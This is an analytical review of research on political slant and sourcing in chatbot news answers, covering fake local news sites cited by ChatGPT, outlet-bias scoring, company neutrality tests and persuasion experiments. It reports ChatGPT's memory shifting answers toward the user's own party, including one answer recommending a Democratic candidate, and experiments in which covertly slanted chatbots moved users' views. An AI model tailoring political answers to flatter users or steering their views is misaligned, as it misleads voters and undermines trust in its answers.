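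*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a more extreme case. Less than two weeks before the election, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories the Beacon had published were about McCann.

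The Beacon is one of ten "local news" sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. The security firm VisionHeight identified a network of 37 sites, including these ten, that promote mostly Democrats. ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in about half of NPR's test responses (19), according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out who runs the sites. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement, and McCann did not respond.

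The Beacon labels its stories as "news articles" in its source code, which programs can read but browsers don't normally display, so the label is more useful for influencing software than readers. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who studies online influence campaigns, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to want chatbots to pick up their message, but that posing as a news outlet crosses the line into deception.

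A list of search results would have shown the same misleading name beside the headline. But NPR also found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, as Huo reports, so a person using Google was less likely to come across the Beacon. Google did this by choosing which pages to return or promote, and the same approach could presumably work in a chatbot. Someone who opened the Beacon might also have noticed that every story was about the same man.

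Chatbots can cite a small site often even if it doesn't imitate a newspaper. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, which Ben Torres Ezrick built by using AI agents to collect information on thousands of candidates from the web. Ezrick wanted both chatbots and people to read the site. In tests by the *Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude used voter guides from established nonprofits in the first round of tests but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second, according to a passage quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026).

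Werdmuller worries mainly that one person controls a source that so many answers use. The citation rates show how fast a new site can displace established ones. A newspaper usually needs years to build a readership, but Claude's sources changed between two rounds of the same test. The rates don't measure whether the site's profiles are slanted, whatever Ezrick's politics.

Chatbots also cite state media. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Ninety percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but this figure is hard to interpret because it combines three different faults. The newsletter Anchor Change reports that about 15% of all the answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet,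 and that the figure was 35% for questions on foreign policy. Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when asked what form of government the United States has.

*Global Times* is a strange source for a chatbot to cite, but the link is easy to spot and gives readers who know the paper a reason to be careful. When a model learns a government script from a biotech company's web page, nothing in the answer shows that the script came from the government.

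### Compared with Google and Bing

Minici and colleagues tested whether AI gives people a narrower selection of news than a search engine does. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked three models for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and American tariffs, and ran the same topics through Google News. This produced 504 lists from the models and 168 from Google News.

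Google News returned an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic over the week. GPT-4o-mini returned 11.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 13.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 15.2, although Gemini's difference from Google News was not statistically significant. Telling the models the reader's wealth, age, sex or political leaning made no significant difference to the results.

The *New York Times* and the *Guardian* were less prominent in the models' lists than in Google News, while Gemini gave more space to Anadolu, Turkey's state-run news agency, which matters when a user asks about Turkish airstrikes. Claude often listed official and campaigning organisations, including the White House and Human Rights Watch, but in the Senate study a year and a half later it almost never cited government websites. The question was different in that study, but so was the model, so what users know about a chatbot's preferred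 sources may soon be out of date.

Minici and colleagues also tested whether business deals affect the choice of sources. They listed 68 outlets with a publicly known OpenAI partnership and found that GPT-4o-mini ranked these higher, and gave them more of the available places, than the other systems did. This could be deliberate favouritism, but partners may also give OpenAI access to pages that other publishers block, in which case the model cites them because it can read their articles. A partnership doesn't guarantee prominence, as the *Guardian* shows, since its owner had announced one with OpenAI three months before the test. The user sees the link but no mention of a deal.

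Zhang and colleagues ran a larger comparison of six AI services with ordinary Google and Bing search, using 55,936 queries. AI answers linked to an average of 4.3 pages, compared with 10.3 on the first page of search results. Of the websites that appeared, 38% came up in both AI and ordinary search, and 37% only in AI. The 37% partly reflects the study's design, because six AI services have more chances to find an unusual website than two search engines do. But even for a single query, an AI service and a search engine had on average less than 40% of their websites in common.

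The two studies seem to disagree about whether chatbots concentrate on a few sources more than search engines do. Minici and colleagues found that the models used fewer news outlets than Google News did, and that GPT-4o-mini relied more heavily on the outlets it used most. Zhang and colleagues found that AI services spread their citations slightly more evenly across websites than Google and Bing did.

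Both findings can be right. Minici and colleagues counted news outlets within a topic, after asking explicitly for ten articles. Zhang and colleagues counted websites of every kind over tens of thousands of queries, where a service may cite a different obscure site each time. Each answer can therefore have few sources while the service as a whole uses many. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that Gemini and Grok scored as more even partly because they cited so little. For a user who asks one question about the news, the small number of sources in the answer matters more than the variety of sources across other people's answers.

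A chatbot asked a question in one language may still rely on news written in another. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) describes an earlier test of Copilot on Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, in which the chatbot relied heavily on English-language outlets from Britain and the United States in every language tested. Someone who asks in Chinese because they want Taiwanese reporting could therefore get a translation of British and American coverage.

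### How researchers score an outlet's politics

Yang's study used questions that people had typed into AI Search Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed AI models and pick the better one. The data cover 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025, with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Of the 366,087 citations in the answers, 9% were to news outlets.

To measure the outlets' politics, Yang used a panel of more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts other researchers had matched to American voter records. An outlet shared mostly by Democrats scores near −1, and one shared mostly by Republicans scores near +1. Yang counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning. If the score were the Republican share of an outlet's sharers minus the Democratic share, an outlet would count as left-leaning once more than two Democrats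 shared it for every Republican.

| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Centre | 85.2% | about 73% | about 75% |
| Right-leaning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

(Yang's text gives 75.2% as the centre share for Google and 72.8% for Perplexity, but the columns add up to 100% only if these are the other way round.)

This method has the advantage that no editor or academic has to decide what counts as left-wing. But it measures only who shares an outlet's articles, so a newspaper could earn a left-leaning score because Democrats share its recipes. The score also covers the whole site and doesn't separate news reports from opinion columns.

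Some of the results look odd. The *New York Times*, CNN and the *Guardian* are in the centre, while PBS is on the left, along with Know Your Meme, a site that explains internet jokes. RBC, a Russian news site, and Sina, a Chinese one, also count as left-leaning, presumably because the few American voters who share them tend to be Democrats. These classifications don't measure where either outlet stands in its own country.

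Three foreign outlets, Spain's *El País*, France's *Le Monde* and Russia's RBC, received 3.9% of the news citations in OpenAI's answers, more than a quarter of the 14.5% that went to left-leaning outlets. If many of these citations were in answers to questions asked in Spanish, French or Russian, they are weak evidence that OpenAI's answers lean left on American politics.

The other common method is to have people judge the content. Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website, places outlets on a scale from extreme left to extreme right and also rates how factual they are. Minici and colleagues used its ratings, as did Zhang and colleagues. This method is at least based on what an outlet publishes, but readers with different politics will disagree about where the centre is. Many ratings are also imprecise. Zhang and colleagues had only a label such as "left-center" for 51% of the ratings and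 had to fill in an average score.

The rating of a single site can affect a whole study's results. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Wikipedia made up almost a third of the rated citations, and Media Bias/Fact Check gave it a credibility score slightly below the middle of the scale. Gemini cited Wikipedia most and had the lowest credibility of any service. It might have scored fairly well if Wikipedia's rating had been higher.

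The choice of rater can reverse a result. Minici and colleagues found that Claude's sources were slightly less factual than those in Google News, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. When they repeated the comparison using Wikipedia editors' reliability ratings of news outlets, Claude's sources were more reliable.

### The argument over left-leaning sources

The numbers in Yang's bottom row are the most striking for conservative critics. Perplexity's models cited left-leaning outlets about 20 times as often as right-leaning ones, Google's about 33 times and OpenAI's about 48 times. Many Americans get their news from conservative outlets, and a chatbot that almost never cites them will tend to miss the stories and objections that appear only there. Conservatives who consider the *New York Times* and CNN left-wing will also think that Yang's method understates the imbalance.

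The left-leaning share of chatbots' news citations depends on how outlets are classified. Classifying the *New York Times* and CNN as left-leaning would raise Perplexity's share only from 23.6% to about 27%, and OpenAI's would barely change because its models seldom cited either one. But Reuters and AP together received 35% of the news citations in OpenAI's answers, so counting them as left-leaning rather than neutral would raise OpenAI's share from 14.5% to about 50%.

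Ordinary search engines show the same imbalance. Zhang and colleagues found that the average source was left of centre in all eight services they tested, including ordinary Google and Bing. Minici and colleagues found that Claude and GPT-4o-mini favoured outlets further to the right than Google News did, while Gemini favoured outlets slightly further to the left. A conservative who goes back from a chatbot to Google to avoid left-leaning sources may not see fewer of them.

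The usual reply to the critics is that quality and political lean are correlated in these ratings. If raters judge more right-leaning outlets than left-leaning ones to be unreliable, a chatbot that avoids unreliable sources will cite fewer right-leaning outlets even if it ignores politics. Yang's results are consistent with this explanation, since about 90% to 96% of the news citations went to outlets rated high quality. But Yang did not test whether quality explains the imbalance.

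The correlation between an outlet's quality and its political leaning would probably have to be very strong to explain the whole 20-to-one imbalance. Suppose there are equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, and that 60% of those on the left but only 20% of those on the right pass a quality test. A chatbot that chose at random among the outlets that passed would cite the left three times as often as the right, which is a large imbalance but far smaller than 20 to one. Other causes probably contribute, such as the number of articles each side publishes, which sites block crawlers, how search engines rank them and what users ask about.

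Critics can also object that the quality ratings are themselves biased. Yang used ratings that combine several lists, including those of NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and professional fact-checkers. If these raters are harsher on conservative outlets for political reasons, they partly create the correlation between rated quality and political lean, so the correlation doesn't answer the complaint that chatbots favor left-leaning outlets. A fairer test would check whether chatbots still favor them among outlets that both conservative and liberal raters consider reliable.

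By Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, the outlets GPT-4o-mini cited were on average both further right and more factual than those in Google News. A likely reason is that citing a news agency instead of a left-leaning newspaper both moves the average towards the centre and raises the factual score.

Differences in quality can't explain the skew among the fake local sites. NewsGuard found left-leaning ones in three times as many answers as right-leaning ones, and it would be hard to defend the Kalamazoo Beacon as a better source than a conservative newspaper. Smith (2026) wrote about NPR's findings for the conservative site Legal Insurrection in *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats*, and the critics have a good case on this point. But their case is about how easily publishers can get their pages into answers, and a Republican network that published as much might be cited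 just as often.

Users seem unlikely to push AI companies toward citing outlets of a particular political leaning or quality. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user preferred one. Users tended to prefer longer answers, but neither the politics nor the quality of the cited outlets made a significant difference.

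## Neutral tone, tests of balance and what readers notice

A chatbot can present a slanted choice of facts in a neutral tone, and tone is easier to train than the choice of facts. Readers can judge the tone from the answer alone, but they need outside knowledge to judge what it leaves out.

### How a chatbot learns an even-handed voice

After pretraining, a model can continue a text in the style of a tabloid, a party leaflet or an encyclopedia, depending on the prompt. Post-training gives it one usual voice. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic does this for its chatbot, Claude. The company writes short descriptions of character traits, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers more than others, to bring Claude's answers closer to them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss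 different views on subjects such as abortion and gun control without offering an opinion.

On Anthropic's own site, Claude also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation. In it, Anthropic instructs Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones and to give balanced information on political questions. Anthropic says the prompt makes a substantial difference but is not foolproof.

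Some of these aims, such as representing several perspectives, concern content as well as tone. But a grader deciding whether to reward an answer may see only that answer. It can easily spot a loaded word, but it can notice a missing fact only if it already knows that fact. A grader model trained on text similar to the chatbot's may have the same gaps as the chatbot.

Suppose a user asks two chatbots what effects a city's new rent cap has had, and they give the following answers. Every statement in both is true.

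> The cap took effect in 2023 and limits rent increases to 3% a year. In the first year, rents in the flats it covers rose by 2.8%, compared with 7.1% in the rest of the city. About 40,000 tenants live in those flats.

> The cap took effect in 2023 and limits rent increases to 3% a year. In the first year, applications to build rental flats fell by 30%, compared with 4% in neighbouring cities. Landlords also sold about 1,200 flats that they had previously let.

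Neither answer contains a loaded word or an opinion, and they are about the same length. Even so, readers of the first will probably think better of the cap than readers of the second. Editing the tone can't fix this, because the tone is already neutral.

Some evidence suggests that slant in real answers works this way. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, a Princeton team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Each participant asked their own ChatGPT account the same questions four times, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told the memory setting, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

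With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party. The average shift was 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale, so it would be hard to notice in a single answer. Some answers changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources cited, and attributes the slant to what the answers emphasised.

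These results are preliminary and depend on AI judges. But the judges had an advantage over an ordinary user because they saw all four answers to a question together, so they could detect a fact missing from one answer if another included it.

### Two companies' tests of balance

AI companies have developed their own tests of political neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, one version asks about "racist border militarization" and another asks why the military isn't protecting a country under invasion.

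GPT-5 then grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing to answer without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Answers to charged liberal questions were less objective than answers to charged conservative ones.

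OpenAI also applied its grading to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That total includes computer code, recipes and homework help. If one response in a thousand were about politics, up to 10% of political responses could show bias. OpenAI itself says the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

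The fault in the two answers about the rent cap is uneven coverage, which is on OpenAI's list. A grader that knew about the fall in building applications could catch it. However, OpenAI left web search out of the test because separate systems retrieve and select the sources, so the test can't detect a slant that enters when a chatbot looks up recent news. OpenAI does not seem to have published a successor to the 2025 test. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still refers to it.

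Anthropic's test, from November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposite sides on 150 topics. One request might be for a persuasive essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. The grader compares the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it gets a low score for even-handedness.

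Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader, so it graded its own answers along with the others. This probably did not matter much, since GPT-5's grades matched Sonnet's 92% of the time. A bigger problem for the comparison is that Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

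In some cases where the graders disagreed, GPT-5 had passed a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. So even a model instructed to look for differences in substance could miss one when the tone was neutral.

Anthropic still runs this test on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, gives a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the improvement came from requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user of one. These tasks are quite different from explaining the news. With scores this close to 100%, the test also can't show much further progress.

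A model could pass the paired test and still give slanted answers to ordinary questions. It might write equally good essays for and against the rent cap, then give the first of the two answers above to everyone who asks what the cap has done. The test would miss this because each of its requests comes from one side or the other. The test can also penalise a model for being accurate. If one side has much stronger evidence, accurate essays for the two sides should differ in the strength of their evidence.

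### Approval from people who disagree

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise the companies' tests for not defining terms such as "balance" rigorously and for not asking people to evaluate the answers. They also call the tests proprietary and opaque, which is more accurate for OpenAI's than for Anthropic's, since Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions. They propose defining a neutral response by how much people on opposing sides of an issue approve of it.

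For a given question, let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval of a response from each side. Some responses can be ruled out because another response gets more approval from one side without losing any from the other. The responses that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier, P. The neutral response, y*, is the one on the frontier for which the two sides' approval is most nearly equal:

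y* = the response y in P with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Stray and colleagues call this the point of maximum equal approval. If equal approval were enough, a refusal that annoyed both sides equally would count as neutral. Such a refusal is not on the frontier if another response pleases both sides more.

To test the definition, the researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. They took ten questions on each issue, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, from Reddit posts. Five models gave their default responses. GPT also wrote a response from each side's perspective and a "balanced" one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

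The study had 7,434 American participants. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues and read one response on each issue, without knowing which model had produced it. They rated every response on seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair", which gives 208,152 ratings. The scores in the table are for the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0 means strong disagreement, 0.5 is the midpoint, 0.75 means agreement and 1 means strong agreement.

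| Response | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
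| GPT 5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

By this measure, the default responses of GPT, Llama, Gemini and Claude all lean liberal, GPT's the most. Grok's default response gets almost equal approval from the two sides, as does the balanced response. But both sides like the balanced response better, so Grok's default was never the most neutral on any issue and rarely reached the frontier.

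Grok's equal average also combines slants in opposite directions. Its responses were more popular with liberals on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and with conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. A user who asks only about deportation still gets the slant on that topic.

On average, people's approval of a balanced response was less than 10% lower than their approval of one that took their own side, although the drop was 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant rejected the balanced response about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Someone with that view sees any inclusion of the other side as a form of bias.

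Some of these scores show weak approval at best. An average of 0.60 is closer to the midpoint than to "agree", and even the best responses rarely got more than 0.70 from either side. The models' default responses did worse when the question was emotionally or politically charged, as OpenAI also found.

The main weakness of this definition is that readers can only judge what they know about. Someone who has never heard that building applications fell after the rent cap can't mark down an answer for leaving it out. Both sides might prefer an answer that omits a fact embarrassing to both. Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out purely factual disputes. They suspect that having to satisfy opposing sides would encourage accuracy, but they did not test this. Equal approval is the wrong standard for a death toll, since a number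 halfway between two armies' claims may please both sides equally and still be false.

### The centre of Swedish politics

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Swedish researchers Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested the neutrality of six models through writing tasks and compared the results with the positions of political parties. They collected 148,302 texts in Swedish shortly before the parliamentary election of September 2026. They combined 107 proposals, such as introducing an aviation tax, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or a social media caption. Each combination had a neutral version, one that presented the proposal as a good idea and one that presented it as a bad idea.

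Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the texts on a scale from 2 (arguing only for the proposal) to −2 (arguing only against it). The researchers compared each model's average in the neutral version with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the country's largest party, which is centre-left, although Grok was almost as close to the conservative Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents this as evidence that most models are near the middle of Swedish politics.

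This is a reasonable summary, but the way the researchers measured distance can make a neutral model look moderate. A party's position on a proposal was always −2, −1, 1 or 2, never 0. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would score 0 on everything, so its distance from a party would be 1 wherever the party had a mild opinion and 2 wherever it had a strong one. The closest party would be the one that answered most mildly, whatever its policies were. GPT comes nearest to this case, because on 77 of the 107 proposals most of its texts were neutral. Being close to a moderate party on this measure may therefore mean that a model shares the party's views or that the model took no side.

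The supposedly neutral version of a task sometimes favored one side. The researchers' own example, an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", calls for one side of the argument. If many of the tasks had similar wording, that could explain why no model argued mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The sorting of the texts also needs checking, since two people were due to review 540 of them but had not finished when the results came out.

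The differences between the models are more convincing, because all six received the same tasks. Grok averaged 1.2 in favour of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged about 0. Grok was also more favourable than the others to banning burqas in public and deporting people for minor offences. On average, it opposed a third legal gender, which the other models generally supported. But its 77 texts on that issue varied widely, with 11 arguing only in favour and 20 only against, so the side a user read could depend on the kind of text they asked for.

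Yet Grok complied more than 93% of the time both when told to argue for a proposal and when told to argue against it. An earlier version of Grok scored 96% on Anthropic's test of paired requests. The versions and languages differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the objection that a model can respond well to requests from both sides and still lean one way when the user does not choose a side.

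The political centre also varies between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues adapted their method from *IssueBench* (2025), a collection of about 2.5 million writing prompts based on real requests to chatbots. In the *IssueBench* study, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the contrast with their own results reflects Sweden's more left-leaning politics, for example on taxes and welfare. If so, a text that seems centrist in Sweden could seem left-wing in the United States.

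A test of this kind measures which side a text supports, not which facts it contains. A grader might classify both answers about the rent cap as one-sided, or both as neutral because they describe the cap without arguing about it. The Swedish study also left out users' earlier conversations, which made a small difference in the Princeton experiment.

### Noticing a slant and being moved by it

People can recognise a political slant when asked to look for one. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. The perception is harder to dismiss as partisan suspicion because Democrats shared it.

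In ordinary use, nobody tells readers to look for slant, and some kinds of slant are easier to identify than others. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues thought Claude was biased because it described the opposing view as "deeply difficult to defend". Readers can see this kind of slant in the wording, but a study that asks people to rate single answers will pick up far less of the slant that comes from omission.

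Other experiments have measured whether a slanted chatbot changes people's views. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants discussed politics with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. In one experiment they formed opinions on unfamiliar topics, and in another they allocated a budget. Their opinions and allocations moved towards the chatbot's bias, whatever their party.

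Although the researchers describe the participants as "unknowingly" using a biased model, some may have recognised the slant and found the arguments convincing anyway. The experiment is good evidence of persuasion, but a change of opinion doesn't show whether a person missed the bias. The experiment probably also overstates the effect of most commercial chatbots, because the researchers deliberately biased the models. The unfamiliar topics are more realistic than they may seem, since people often ask a chatbot about a news story because they know little about it.

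Slanted writing assistants can have a similar effect, even though the user is nominally the author. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards. Bruinsma and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that AI can shift people's views, sometimes without their noticing.

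*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that this happens because people who write with an AI assistant spend less effort searching their memory for ideas and more effort judging and developing the ideas it gives them. If that is right, a careful writer could reject every suggestion that looks slanted and still never think of a point the assistant left out. Something similar may happen to people who read a chatbot's account of the news, although reading an answer is a different task from writing a post.

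Noticing a distortion doesn't necessarily make people reject it. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which was which. AI help made the writers seem more opinionated, competent and positive, among other changes. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after the researchers pointed the distortions out. In further tests with 8,798 readers, the more the AI distorted the text, the more they trusted the writer and the more the text persuaded them.

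When Röttger and colleagues used participants' ratings to reduce the distortions that participants objected to, people became less willing to accept the text. This casts doubt on the idea that users will turn away from biased AI text once they know about the bias, although these distortions concern how a writer comes across, not a slant in the news. A company that trained its chatbot only on what users prefer would have little reason to remove such distortions.

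### Trust in chatbots and distrust of the news

People can trust a chatbot as a source without examining any particular answer. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who use AI chatbots trust news from them, compared with 17% of people who don't use them. A single survey can't show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or use leads them to trust. The figures also don't measure how well users detect bias, because a person can trust a chatbot for good reasons, for bad ones or out of habit.

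*Action, Ease & Personalization*, a 2026 report by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), looks at these attitudes more closely. In October 2025, CNTI researchers interviewed 53 people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed current events. The interviewees shared their screens, showed how they used a chatbot and went through some of their earlier conversations.

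Most of them trusted chatbots in general but distrusted the news media, except for the outlets they had chosen themselves. They criticised the media for bias, sensationalism and commercial motives, but when a chatbot gave a wrong answer, they were forgiving and tried again. Few knew much about how journalists or chatbots work. They often called an outlet "credible", but hardly anyone could explain how to judge credibility, beyond vague ideas about political slant.

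Most of the people CNTI interviewed could not describe how they would tell a good newspaper from a poor one, even though they follow the news and already use AI. This matters for Steinert and Kazenwadel's argument that a critical citizen may be able to make that distinction. A visible outlet name helps readers less if they have no clear idea of what makes an outlet reliable. It still helps them somewhat, since a person can learn from experience that a paper favours one party without knowing anything about editing.

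The interviewees disagreed about whether chatbots are biased. Some worried about bias, while others considered chatbots less biased than other sources, and many in India saw them as neutral aggregators of information. These are opinions about chatbots and the media in general. CNTI did not test whether people see less bias in a machine's text than in a journalist's, which would require showing them the same article under both labels.

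Interviewees usually checked an answer when it contradicted what they already believed or when a mistake could have serious consequences, as with a legal procedure. Linked sources tended to reassure them even without opening them. Readers would rarely check the first answer about the rent cap, because it sounds reasonable and most of them have nothing at stake. The Princeton result makes this more concerning, because if a chatbot's memory moves its answers towards the user's own party, the answers slant in the direction the user is least likely to question.

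The 53 interviews offer a plausible explanation of how someone can trust a chatbot, worry about bias in general and still rarely check an answer. They can't show how common any of this is, and CNTI chose not to give percentages.

### What a warning of bias does

If people don't look for bias on their own, a warning might help. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most orthodox academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Participants discussed the belief with ChatGPT in three rounds of messages. ChatGPT was instructed to argue for the economists' view and remain truthful.

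Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen and another quarter read that chatbots can have biases, in no particular direction, which AI companies try to correct. The rest read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards sources that sided with the other party. Half of this group got a stronger warning, which included information about the possible political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a picture of him with a politician from the other party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

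| Before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 | – |
| Light warning of bias towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strong warning of bias towards the other party | 0.86 | 28% |

The strong warning also reduced the share of people who gave up the belief completely or switched to the economists' view, from 34.4% to 22.1%. But ChatGPT still caused a drop in agreement among warned participants that was more than 70% as large as the drop among people who had seen no warning.

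The strong warning lowered general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, while its effect on the belief works out to roughly 0.24. So people can become harder to persuade in one conversation without losing much of their trust in chatbots. Warned participants also became less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, which is a drawback if the chatbot would have been right.

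Democrats read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards Republican sources, while Republicans read that it leaned towards Democratic ones. Afterwards, more people in both groups described ChatGPT as biased against their own party. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between the parties in how much the warning reduced persuasion. What people are told about a chatbot can evidently affect how biased they think it is, whatever its answers contain.

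The experiment did not test whether a warning helps people tell a slanted answer from a fair one. ChatGPT defended the view that most academic economists hold, so by that standard the warning made people more resistant to sound arguments. It might work equally well against slanted arguments, but the participants never saw any. A warning that reduces belief in good and bad answers alike would mainly benefit people who use a chatbot that is wrong more often than right.

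Transcripts of the conversations are more encouraging in one respect, because participants who got the strong warning wrote more and argued back more. The researchers had considered that warned participants might lose interest or dismiss what ChatGPT wrote, but found little sign of either. Arguing can bring out missing information, since a user who objects that a rent cap must have costs may get the chatbot to mention the fall in building applications. However, the participants were defending beliefs they already held against a chatbot that openly disagreed with them. A tenant who is pleased to read that the cap kept rents down has much less reason to object.

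## Whether source links let a reader check an answer

Many chatbots now attach links to their answers, so a reader who doubts a death toll can open the page and look for the number. This is the main objection to the claim that chatbots make media bias especially hard to identify. Google makes a similar argument when defending its AI Overviews in a legal dispute, saying that people can simply verify the source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*.

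The objection works only if the answer has a link, the linked page supports the sentence, the model took the sentence from that page, and the reader opens the page. Even then, the answer can still be biased by what it leaves out, because a link documents only what the answer includes.

### Missing links and links that don't support the answer

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of chatbots' news answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four chatbots 30 news questions in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025).

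They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Problem with sources | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | about 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | about 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | about 10% |

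The 31% includes answers with no links at all, so it is not the share of links that fail to support a claim. Gemini produced more than half of the answers with significant source problems, and the rate for the other three chatbots together was about 18%.

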